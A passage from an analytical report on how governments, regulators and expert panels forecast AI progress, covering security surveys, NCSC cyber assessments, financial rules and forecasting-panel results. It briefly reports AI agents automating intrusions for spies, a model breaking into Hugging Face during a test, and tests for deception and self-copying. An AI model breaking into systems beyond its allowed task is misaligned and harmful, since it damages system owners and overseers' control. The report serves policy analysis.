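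Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. In their written answers, respondents added that the government has no threshold or procedure for turning a sign into a decision. People commonly accept a forecast but leave their plans unchanged because they expect to act when they see the system coming. That approach requires both a reliable warning and a procedure for acting on it.

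The survey's most quoted result is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they think society should accept. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 of the 111 respondents. Another quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level. Still, those 34 are far from dismissing the risk, and they work, or used to work, in the institutions that would have to respond.

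### What the practitioners say about their colleagues

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report near-universal agreement in respondents' free-text answers that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress and adapts slowly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Respondents described colleagues only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago, and plans that don't account for AI agents.

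If it holds up, this would be direct evidence of dismissal inside government. One reason for doubt is that the question asked for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI. Respondents who thought their colleagues had it about right had no natural way to say so, and could skip the question because it was optional. The researchers used language models to pick out themes and then read the answers themselves, but they published no count to support "near-universal".

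The respondents are also unusual. Of those who took part, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so their answers show what AI specialists think of everybody else, and specialists in most subjects think their colleagues neglect that subject. The institute recruited them through its professional networks and suggestions from other participants, and paid each $150. It sent 350 invitations. If every invitee who didn't take part expected AGI after 2035, the share expecting it by then would fall from 80% to about 25%. That is an extreme assumption, but the survey can't show how far it is from the truth.

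The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was a partner in the project, is also behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It would therefore welcome results that show alarm among generals. But two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and the report describes its sampling openly. Recruitment is a bigger problem than funding, because people who agree to spend 40 minutes on the dangers of AI are likely to worry about them whoever funds the survey.

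Some evidence still supports the respondents' complaint. In the institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author says that many respondents had to revise their own predictions in the previous few months, and the survey's written answers mention forecasts getting shorter. If people who follow AI professionally underestimated the pace of progress, colleagues who don't follow it probably underestimated it more.

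Some respondents said that the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others, and one said that leaders expect too much of current systems while misjudging how hard it is to fit them into military equipment. Many called today's models unreliable. A vocal minority rejected the concept of AGI, arguing that companies define it to attract investment. These views are compatible with expecting fast progress, since an officer can distrust a chatbot's intelligence summary today and still expect AI to outperform analysts in five years.

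Others pointed out that the government can't test AI systems independently and has to rely on vendors' claims, which Cybersecurity Dive highlighted as a regulatory capture concern. An official who discounts a forecast may therefore be doing so because they distrust the vendor, which outsiders can't distinguish from a low opinion of AI.

### Others who expect institutions to fall behind

Foreign policy experts are even more pessimistic about institutions. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) summarises a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, about the world in 2035. Only 5% of the experts expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 80% expected fragmented governance. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

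The 5% figure is weak evidence of how capable these experts expect AI to become, because someone who expects slow progress and even slower courts would give the same answer as someone who expects superintelligence. The survey is mostly about who will have advanced AI and who will govern it. The experts split almost evenly on who will have it, with 46% expecting only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035 and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Brandt and Segal trace the split to a technical disagreement. If progress keeps requiring ever more data and computing power, few can afford it, whereas a breakthrough in design would make it cheap. A supervisor would need different controls in the two cases, because a small team can monitor five companies but nobody can monitor everyone who owns a few good chips.

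These experts mostly advise and comment; they don't run the institutions they are judging. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two older surveys of elected officials from US counties, towns and cities, one of 524 officials in spring 2022 and one of another 504 a year later, before and after ChatGPT's launch. A survey organisation drew both samples at random, so enthusiasm for AI had less influence on who took part than in the security survey.

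The officials expected AI to have large effects between 2025 and 2050. Large majorities thought it would increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and 48% expected fewer local jobs. Yet 57% thought it unlikely that their own government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make them. These views are compatible, since effects in 2045 may not require decisions in 2024. But the officials may also have seen AI as a large problem for someone else to handle. Boston and other local governments were already writing AI policies at about that time.

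ChatGPT changed the officials' views on regulation more than their expectations of AI. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in what officials expected AI to do to jobs, health or democracy by 2050, although officials were much gloomier the second time when asked separately about the period to 2100. Different people took part each year, so the surveys can't show whether any individual changed their mind. They are also too old to show what local officials believe in 2026, but they do show that a striking new capability can raise demand for action without much effect on the forecasts people report.

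### Dismissal, or belief without action?

The better-supported of the two explanations is that institutions believe AI is advancing quickly but don't act on that belief. Half of financial firms expected AGI by 2030, but few of them counted it as a risk. Most regulators consider AI-driven cyber threats a top danger, but hardly any collect data on them. Security practitioners expect AGI within about six years and report that their government has no procedure for acting on a warning. Telling these groups that AI is advancing quickly would only repeat what they already believe.

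There is less evidence of dismissal, but it isn't negligible. A third of regulators did not expect agentic AI by 2030, and the security practitioners describe colleagues who are dismissive. The way the survey recruited respondents made those colleagues unlikely to take part. If they are as numerous as the respondents suggest, a random sample of national security officials would give later dates for AGI than 2032, perhaps much later.

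The two problems can also reinforce each other. An authority that collects no data on AI won't see how many of its banks are running agents, so its staff have less reason to expect agents, which gives them less reason to collect the data. In that case, the authority's low expectations of AI begin with a shortage of staff.

An official who doubts that agents will work needs a demonstration, while one who expects them to work but has no budget needs money, staff or a deadline. The published results give beliefs and actions separately, so they can't show how many officials are in each position. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance could find out by comparing answers it already has. If the authorities that expect agentic AI by 2030 are much more likely than the others to be planning data collection, beliefs are driving preparation, but if both groups are equally likely to be planning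 it, better forecasts alone would probably change little.

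## What rate of AI progress do official risk documents assume?

Officials seldom share their personal forecasts outside their own offices. Banks, hospitals and power companies plan from what officials publish, such as threat assessments, supervisory guidance, risk registers and answers to parliament. Hardly any of these documents contain a forecast of AI progress, but they all rely on assumptions about it, which a reader can often infer.

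### Five questions to ask of a document

Readers can judge what rate of AI progress a risk document assumes by looking first at the AI abilities it names and then at how far ahead it looks. If a threat assessment covers AI-written phishing emails but leaves out break-ins by AI agents, a security team that relies on it will prepare for phishing. People often keep using a document after the period it covers has ended because nobody has withdrawn it.

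Outcomes described as unlikely in a risk document deserve the closest reading, because readers take the word as permission not to prepare. In British intelligence assessments, terms for probability have fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means 25% to 35%, a "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. A hospital manager may read "unlikely" as "we can ignore this" when the analyst meant a chance of roughly one in three.

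The last two questions are how often a document's authors review it and what would make them revise it early, since both affect how long it can stay wrong. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, so authors who wrote in October 2025 and review every two years would have missed the whole rise. A useful trigger for early revision is an observable event that somebody is obliged to act on, and a promise to keep the matter under review includes neither the event nor the obligation.

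The five answers show what a reader who trusted the document would plan for, which may differ from what its authors privately think. Authors may leave AI out because a colleague's document covers it or because their best evidence is secret.

### What the NCSC called unlikely

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published a series of assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks. They suit the method well because the analysts commit to dates and probabilities.

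NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, looked two years ahead. It rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. Novices would gain most in phishing and nothing in "lateral movement", getting from one machine to others inside a network. Even the most capable states would gain little there, and there was only a realistic possibility that AI would help them build malware. The analysts reasoned that these stages depend on human expertise and on good training data, which few attackers have. They judged more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025.

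The assessment also states its assumption about progress, which is rare. It assumes no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years, and the analysts wanted that assumption kept under review. But their example of transformative AI was AGI, which set the threshold too high to prompt a review. A series of ordinary product releases has since made AI much better at hacking, and officials would not have had to recognise any of them as a breakthrough of that kind.

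The NCSC also suggested watching for more numerous, complex and damaging attacks, which would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI well. This sign is useful for confirming a judgement afterwards, but it's a poor trigger for preparing because it appears at the same time as the damage.

The NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. It expected the most significant development by 2027 to be AI that helps find and exploit flaws in software. It was almost certain that AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation, which had already fallen to days. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged. It thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed by 2027, and that skilled people would still need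 to be involved.

In the same assessment, the analysts wrote "Technical surprise is likely," which means a 55% to 75% chance on the official scale. Yet they gave no review date and named no event that would prompt a new assessment. A careful reader should have expected the document to become outdated and checked for a replacement every few months, though few security teams have time to do that.

### What had happened by December 2026

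The 2024 judgement about advanced uses seems to have held for the year it covered, but it looks weaker over the full two years. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese spies had used its coding tool to automate most elements of attacks on around 30 companies and government bodies, a few of which succeeded. According to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about 100 experts quoted in Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*, the humans intervened "only at critical decision points". A security chief still using the 2024 assessment that autumn, within its stated period, would have expected AI to help far more with phishing and research than with running an intrusion.

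The spying campaign fits the 2025 assessment much better. People stayed in the loop, as the analysts had predicted, but had much less to do than that phrase suggests. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack.

Whether the NCSC's 2025 judgement held through the rest of 2026 depends on what counts as an attack. It clearly did not hold on test networks, since AI models have taken over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks without human help. But those networks had no staff defending them, and nobody outside the laboratory lost anything. OpenAI's disclosure in July that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test is harder to classify, because the systems were real but no criminal or spy had set out to attack them. The judgement has failed if it was about what AI can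 do, but if it was about hostile groups using fully automated attacks, disproving it would take evidence of such an attack, which neither case provides.

Evidence about ordinary attacks points to slower change. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods, such as known flaws, stolen passwords and tricking staff. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in exploitation. As an example of the surge, the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

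These counts can miss AI's part in an attack. If an intruder uses an AI agent to find an unpatched server, the incident is recorded as a familiar attack through a known flaw. The figures therefore show that attackers' methods have changed little, but not how much of the work AI now does.

Even if the "unlikely" event has happened, one case can't show whether the NCSC's probabilities are too low, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. The bigger problem is how readers use such a number. In a typical risk register, "unlikely" becomes a 2 out of 5, the same score that let the invented bank leave its voice check unchanged. Plenty of institutions would insure a building against a 30% chance of destruction within two years, yet the same odds in a risk register can lead to no action.

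### New judgements for 2028

In spring 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that frontier AI was already helping adversaries find and exploit flaws at scale. In June he announced a new judgement that it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in ageing technology across critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). In May 2025 the agency had already judged it highly likely that faster exploitation of known flaws would add to the threat to critical infrastructure, especially to poorly secured industrial equipment. It is hard to check afterwards whether a threat has increased, but the June judgement can be tested by whether attackers have used AI in this way by 2028.

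The November 2026 annual review added that attackers were highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, and that China and Russia would routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published the same month, also has a 2028 horizon. It appeared eighteen months after the 2025 assessment, which came fifteen months after the first.

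A forecast of such a ransomware attack "by 2028" covers the whole period up to then, so a water company that reads 2028 as the date when the problem begins has misunderstood it. Suppose the chance of an attack is 85% by the end of 2028, about 26 months after the review, and the risk is the same each month. The chance of no attack in the first 12 months is then 0.15 raised to the power 12/26, or about 0.42. That means a 58% chance of an attack within the first year and about an even chance within ten months. These early figures would be lower if the risk grew over time.

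The agency's published position still mostly assumes continuity. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) goes further, reporting that the agency expects AI to scale up existing tactics more than to find new vulnerabilities. That would be odd, because researchers using AI had just found two critical flaws in a programming language behind some 70% of websites. The news report may have confused new flaws in old software with new kinds of attack, which the 2025 assessment calls "novel threat vectors" and contrasts with existing techniques.

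In December, within weeks of the new assessment, the NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which declared that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The agency evidently responds to events between assessments, but it does so through speeches and blog posts, and a company that built its plans around the May 2025 document would have had to notice them.

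The spending suggests that the agency believes its warnings. Martin reports funding of £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The government also planned a four-week pilot in which AI models search its networks for flaws. It expanded the pilot to live systems, where the models found hundreds of possible problems. The agency expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack, but it warns that they will have to invest to use it. However, most of the American cybersecurity specialists surveyed in 2026 expected AI to favour attackers.

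The slower assessments may have done less harm than their wording suggests. Most of the precautions the NCSC recommends are old ones, such as keeping devices up to date, limiting administrators' access and backing up important data, and they are worth taking whether AI improves quickly or slowly. The forecast matters more for deciding how fast to act and how much to spend, such as whether a hospital should replace an obsolete scanner this year or in 2030, or whether a two-week patching cycle is still short enough.

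### Financial rules and reviews

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, published a report on AI in April 2025. It warned that if many firms rely on the same few models, they may all misjudge a risk in the same way. It also warned that trading systems might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The second danger assumes a capable and fairly independent system, so the committee was considering more than chatbots. But it gave no date for these dangers, stressed how uncertain AI's development is, and proposed to monitor it.

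Monitoring is a reasonable response to uncertainty if someone has decided what observation would lead to action. Otherwise, each new piece of evidence can justify more monitoring. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee made a similar complaint, criticising the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which regulates how firms treat customers) and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked for AI-specific stress tests, and for practical guidance from the FCA by the end of 2026.

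In a stress test, the authority gives firms a bad scenario and asks them to show how they would cope. Writing that scenario would expose officials' assumptions about AI progress, which monitoring leaves hidden. They would have to decide whether the AI produces bad credit scores or can empty accounts at a thousand banks in a night, and what year to set the scenario in. The committee's members did not have to make that forecast, and their recommendations don't depend on one. The FCA has also begun to look further ahead, starting a review in January 2026 of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond.

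American bank supervisors took a different approach, which for a long time required no view of AI. In 2011, when banks' models mostly estimated things like loan losses, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on "model risk". They told banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge it, and to review each model at least once a year. The guidance stayed in force for fifteen years, and its principles were broad enough that many banks later applied them to machine learning.

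The annual review rests on the assumption that a model stays much the same between reviews. A bank that rents its AI from a developer may see the product change several times in that period. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by November it had released both Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, with the score on freelance projects rising about tenfold. Under the guidance, banks could review more often and were expected to when circumstances changed, but a bank that did the minimum could have been running a system two releases newer than the one it had approved.

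### The national register and the House of Lords

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a secret government assessment of emergencies, from pandemics to attacks on the power grid. The register estimates the likelihood of malicious events over two years and of accidents and natural hazards over five. The government treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually weakens security or prosperity, and published a separate analysis of such risks in July 2025. Sudden harm from AI would therefore appear in the register under other headings, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. A local emergency planner who works through the register's scenarios will find none about a sudden jump in what AI can do.

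The government's most direct answer about advanced AI came in the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, when Baroness Berger asked ministers for their assessment of when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He did not give a government estimate of the date.

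Baroness Berger then thanked the minister, Lord Leong, for indicating that superintelligence was expected "over the course of the next couple of years". A few minutes later Lord Ranger told the House that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Lord Leong corrected neither of them. When Lord Markham asked whether the government was preparing its own forecast and when the House would see it, the minister talked about investment and skills.

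An oral answer is limited evidence for judging a government, and ministers avoid committing themselves to dates on many subjects, but the government's published plans also give some indication of the progress it expects. Lord Leong said that the government would equip some 10 million people with AI skills by 2030. That target makes most sense if people who work with AI are still valuable in 2030, yet he had just cited a forecast that AI might exceed them that same year. Both could be true, since adoption may lag far behind capability, but nobody in the exchange made that argument.

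He did mention something close to a trigger, saying that the AI Security Institute tests frontier models against "clear red lines", including the ability to deceive and to copy themselves without human help. He did not explain what the government would do if a model crossed one. He was replying to Lord Tarassenko, who had asked for an expert group on the growing pace of progress and cited the International AI Safety Report's finding that capabilities were improving faster than anticipated.

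### Documents that expect fast progress

Some official documents assume rapid progress. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned leaders in every kind of organisation that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports concern that leaders in smaller organisations were not treating the matter as urgent.

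Around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, set out five scenarios for AI in 2030. They ranged from highly capable autonomous systems to a future in which AI disappoints. The office was asking officials to consider several rates of progress two months before the NCSC, another part of the same government, assumed no breakthrough for two years. Using scenarios avoids relying on a single forecast that could be wrong, but it lets each department plan for whichever scenario suits it.

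The table shows how each document answers the five questions. "None" means the document gives no specific answer, which may have been deliberate.

| Document | Abilities named | Looks to | Called unlikely | Review | Trigger for early revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | Phishing, research on targets, some malware | Two years ahead | More advanced uses before 2025 | No date; replaced after 15 months | A breakthrough in transformative AI |
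| NCSC, May 2025 | Finding and exploiting flaws; partial automation | 2027 | Fully automated advanced attacks | No date; replaced after 18 months | None |
| Bank of England, April 2025 | Credit and trading decisions; exploiting market stress | No fixed date | None | Continuing monitoring | None |
| Treasury Committee, January 2026 | AI already in use in finance; shocks caused by AI | End of 2026 for guidance | None | None | None, but stress tests would require a scenario |
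| US model-risk guidance, 2011 | None; covers quantitative models | No date | None | Banks review models yearly; guidance lasted 15 years | None for the guidance itself |
| National Risk Register | AI mostly treated as a chronic risk | Two or five years | Varies by scenario | Periodic updates | None specific to AI |
| Lords answer, February 2026 | AI that exceeds human capabilities | 2030, attributed to "some experts" | None | None | "Red lines" in tests, with no stated response |
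| Five Eyes alert, June 2026 | AI that transforms attack and defence | Months | None | None | None |
| Government scenarios, 2023 | Five different levels | 2030 | None; no probabilities | None | None |

Expecting fast progress evidently doesn't lead authors to plan to revise their assessments. The Five Eyes agencies expected change within months but set no date for a review. The assessment that assumed the least progress has the most explicit trigger for revision.

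### Do technology-neutral rules avoid the problem?

Many regulators would object that they shouldn't forecast AI. The FCA has said it has no plans for extra rules on AI because its existing rules cover what matters. Those rules require firms to aim for good outcomes for their customers and to make a named executive responsible for each part of the business. Such rules are "technology-neutral", meaning they specify the result and leave the method to the firm.

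The case for broad rules is strong. Detailed rules written for chatbots in 2023 would be a poor fit for agents that move money, while a duty to treat customers fairly covers both. Supervisors are also short of AI specialists, and a firm usually knows more about its own systems than they do. When an unforeseen model appears, a supervisor can question banks about it at once under existing rules. Lord Leong made a similar argument in February, when he promised to legislate where necessary, but carefully, so as not to stifle innovation.

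Some rules leave the forecast of AI progress to the firms they regulate. UK payment law requires a bank to check a customer in at least two of three ways: something the customer knows, something the customer has, and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint or a voice. The text contains no forecast and has not gone out of date. But a voice is useful as proof only while other people find it hard to copy. The rules make the bank responsible for keeping false matches rare, so the bank has to judge when voice cloning will become good enough to pass its checks. That judgment may end up as a score of 2 in a risk register, with the next review a year away.

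That can work if the regulator checks what firms are assuming, but many do not. In the Cambridge survey, 43% of financial authorities had no plans to collect data even on how firms use AI. Such a supervisor depends on hundreds of forecasts that it hasn't seen and that the firms may never have written down.

Neutral rules are good at staying relevant as technology changes, but they do little to help firms decide when to act. A bank can't tell from a duty to prevent harm whether to start an 18-month replacement now or next year. Regulators could keep the neutral text and also publish a short statement of what they expect AI to be able to do over the next two years, with a review date. The NCSC's assessments already come close to this, and people can at least see their mistakes and correct them.

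Fast progress can also lead regulators to abandon technology-neutral rules. In April 2026 the American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing rapidly.

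## How far apart are the forecasts of experts, practitioners and the public?

An institution that doesn't want to make its own forecast of AI progress can use an existing one, but these differ widely. In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, while US national security practitioners surveyed at about the same time gave 2032. Much of the 18-year gap probably comes from different definitions of AGI, and nobody has asked both groups the same question.

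### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people about AI roughly once a month since June 2025 and will run for at least three years. The institute looked for the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. It found them through citation counts, conference papers, the staff lists of AI companies and think tanks, and recommendations from people it had already invited (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

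The panel started with 339 experts. According to the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, 119 of them work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and weights their answers to match the US population.

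Panel members see background facts and past data before they answer. They usually give a range as well as a middle estimate, and the institute bases part of their pay on their accuracy. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the typical superforecaster 90 and the typical member of the public 29.

The panel's main weakness is that only 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists (7%) joined it, according to Murphy and colleagues. The main conclusions stayed the same when they reweighted the answers to make the participants resemble everyone on the lists. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers can look up, which don't include an expert's private opinion of AI.

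### AGI by 2050, a day's programming by 2030

The panel's dates for AGI come from its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

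The institute first asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Multiplying the experts' answers together gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at around 2057. This is rough because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Even so, saying that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 overstates the panel's confidence.

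The same survey asked panel members about a nearer milestone, when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The question used the time horizon measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

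So the typical expert expects AI to do a day's programming fairly reliably two decades before AGI. These forecasts are consistent, because software is only one occupation and the AGI definition covers every desk job, but they show that you can't infer much about someone's other expectations from a late AGI date. The 2030 date is probably more useful to a bank's security chief, because an AI that can do a day's skilled software work can probably also do a good deal of hacking.

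The superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts on both questions, whereas in the panel's first three surveys they had usually expected less progress when the two groups differed. The institute also asked people twice, nine months apart, how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-level scale of technologies' impact. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, while the public's hardly changed.

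The public also thinks a major AI disaster is less likely than experts and superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its panel's estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. These estimates come from the panel's ninth survey, in May and June. The tenth, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran until 7 July and covered AI's benefits. Neither report gives a new date for AGI.

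### A 23% that was not a probability

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the panel read descriptions of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the "rapid" one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

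They had asked what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than asking for those chances. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of an online forum where the institute had posted its results, noticed the problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, works out how it affects the numbers.

In a simplified version of titotal's example, an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will choose it if progress isn't. On average, she should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36% of the panel, to choose "rapid". She should therefore answer 36%, but a reader who takes that as her own probability of rapid progress overstates it by more than half. Her best answer is 36% because the institute penalises the square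 of the error. If it penalised the size of the error instead, she would do better to answer 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

An expert could also answer 23% while being certain that progress will be moderate, because some colleagues always call progress rapid. Many people probably wrote down their own probability instead of predicting their colleagues' answers. One superforecaster on the panel said he did this. The published average therefore mixes answers to at least two questions, and nobody can separate them.

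The institute corrected its paper and its launch post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that researchers can score forecasts of the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It also said that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepted both points and suggested also asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario. That would have been better, because the corrected text describes the 23% accurately but can't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. A risk manager who tells a board that experts see a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 would therefore be misreporting the survey.

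A comment on titotal's post makes a separate objection that the slow scenario already requires a lot of progress. It includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. The commenter put the chance of that much progress by 2030 at well below one in a thousand. Panel members who agreed had no lower option, so "slow" was still their best match. Someone who picks the slow scenario may therefore expect almost no progress, or more than many institutions have planned for.

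### Economists, AI professionals and the public

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put similar scenarios to five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it.

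In their moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. This time respondents gave a probability for each scenario, again based on whether a panel of experts would judge it the best match. Economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters gave 45%, 42% and 13%, and the public 41%, 41% and 18%.

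The 14% for rapid progress is well below the panel's 23%. This gap is consistent with titotal's arithmetic, since asking for a share of votes tends to raise low numbers. But the respondents and the date also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the wording contributed.

The public gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists or the superforecasters did. Yet on the expert panel, members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons. They may expect less on specific measures, such as benchmark scores, but still find a dramatic story about 2030 fairly plausible, and directors could well do the same.

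Forecasts varied more within each group than between groups. The middle half of the AI professionals gave the slow scenario a probability of about 17% to 60%. A regulator may hear very different forecasts from an economist and an AI engineer, but two engineers might differ just as much. The expert panel shows the same pattern. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were statistically significant, not many more than chance alone would produce.

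Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they differ on what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they differ on how soon such AI will arrive. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the median AI professional expected 5.3%. A board that expects AI to have little effect on its market may therefore agree with AI researchers about what the technology will be able to do.

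### The forecasts side by side

The table also includes the older survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

| Group | Asked | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April to May 2026 | AGI: outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, at up to five times the cost, and most of the panel agrees | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
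| Panel superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| US national security practitioners | April to July 2026 | AGI: human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032 |
| Financial regulators | October 2025 to January 2026 | AGI: matches humans on all tasks | 28% expect it by 2030 |
| Financial firms | October 2025 to January 2026 | The same | 50% expect it by 2030 |
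| AI researchers | 2023 | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| Economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | Experts judge "rapid" the best match for AI in 2030 | 14% chance |
| Superforecasters | October 2025 to February 2026 | The same | 13% chance |
| US public | October 2025 to February 2026 | The same | 18% chance |
| Panel experts | April to May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Median 2030 |
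| Panel superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | Median 2028 |
| Panel members of the public | April to May 2026 | The same | Median 2037 |
| Company boards | Never | No comparable question | None |

The figures for regulators and firms are shares of people who expect AGI by 2030, while the economists' 14% is an average probability. If every regulator saw a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, none of them would "expect" it, and the table would show 0% for regulators.

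Leaders of AI companies expect AGI soonest. According to the summary in *Introducing LEAP*, they have publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The security practitioners' date is much closer to that range than to the panel's date.

### Why do security practitioners expect AGI sooner than the experts?

The two definitions of AGI set very different standards. "Human-level" could mean the level of an ordinary person, whereas the panel's AGI has to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues. It also has to do so in every desk occupation, so its arrival date depends on the hardest one. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers, but only half of all psychotherapists, wouldn't count. Nor would a system that is too expensive or that its developer keeps for internal use, although a hostile state might still want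 it.

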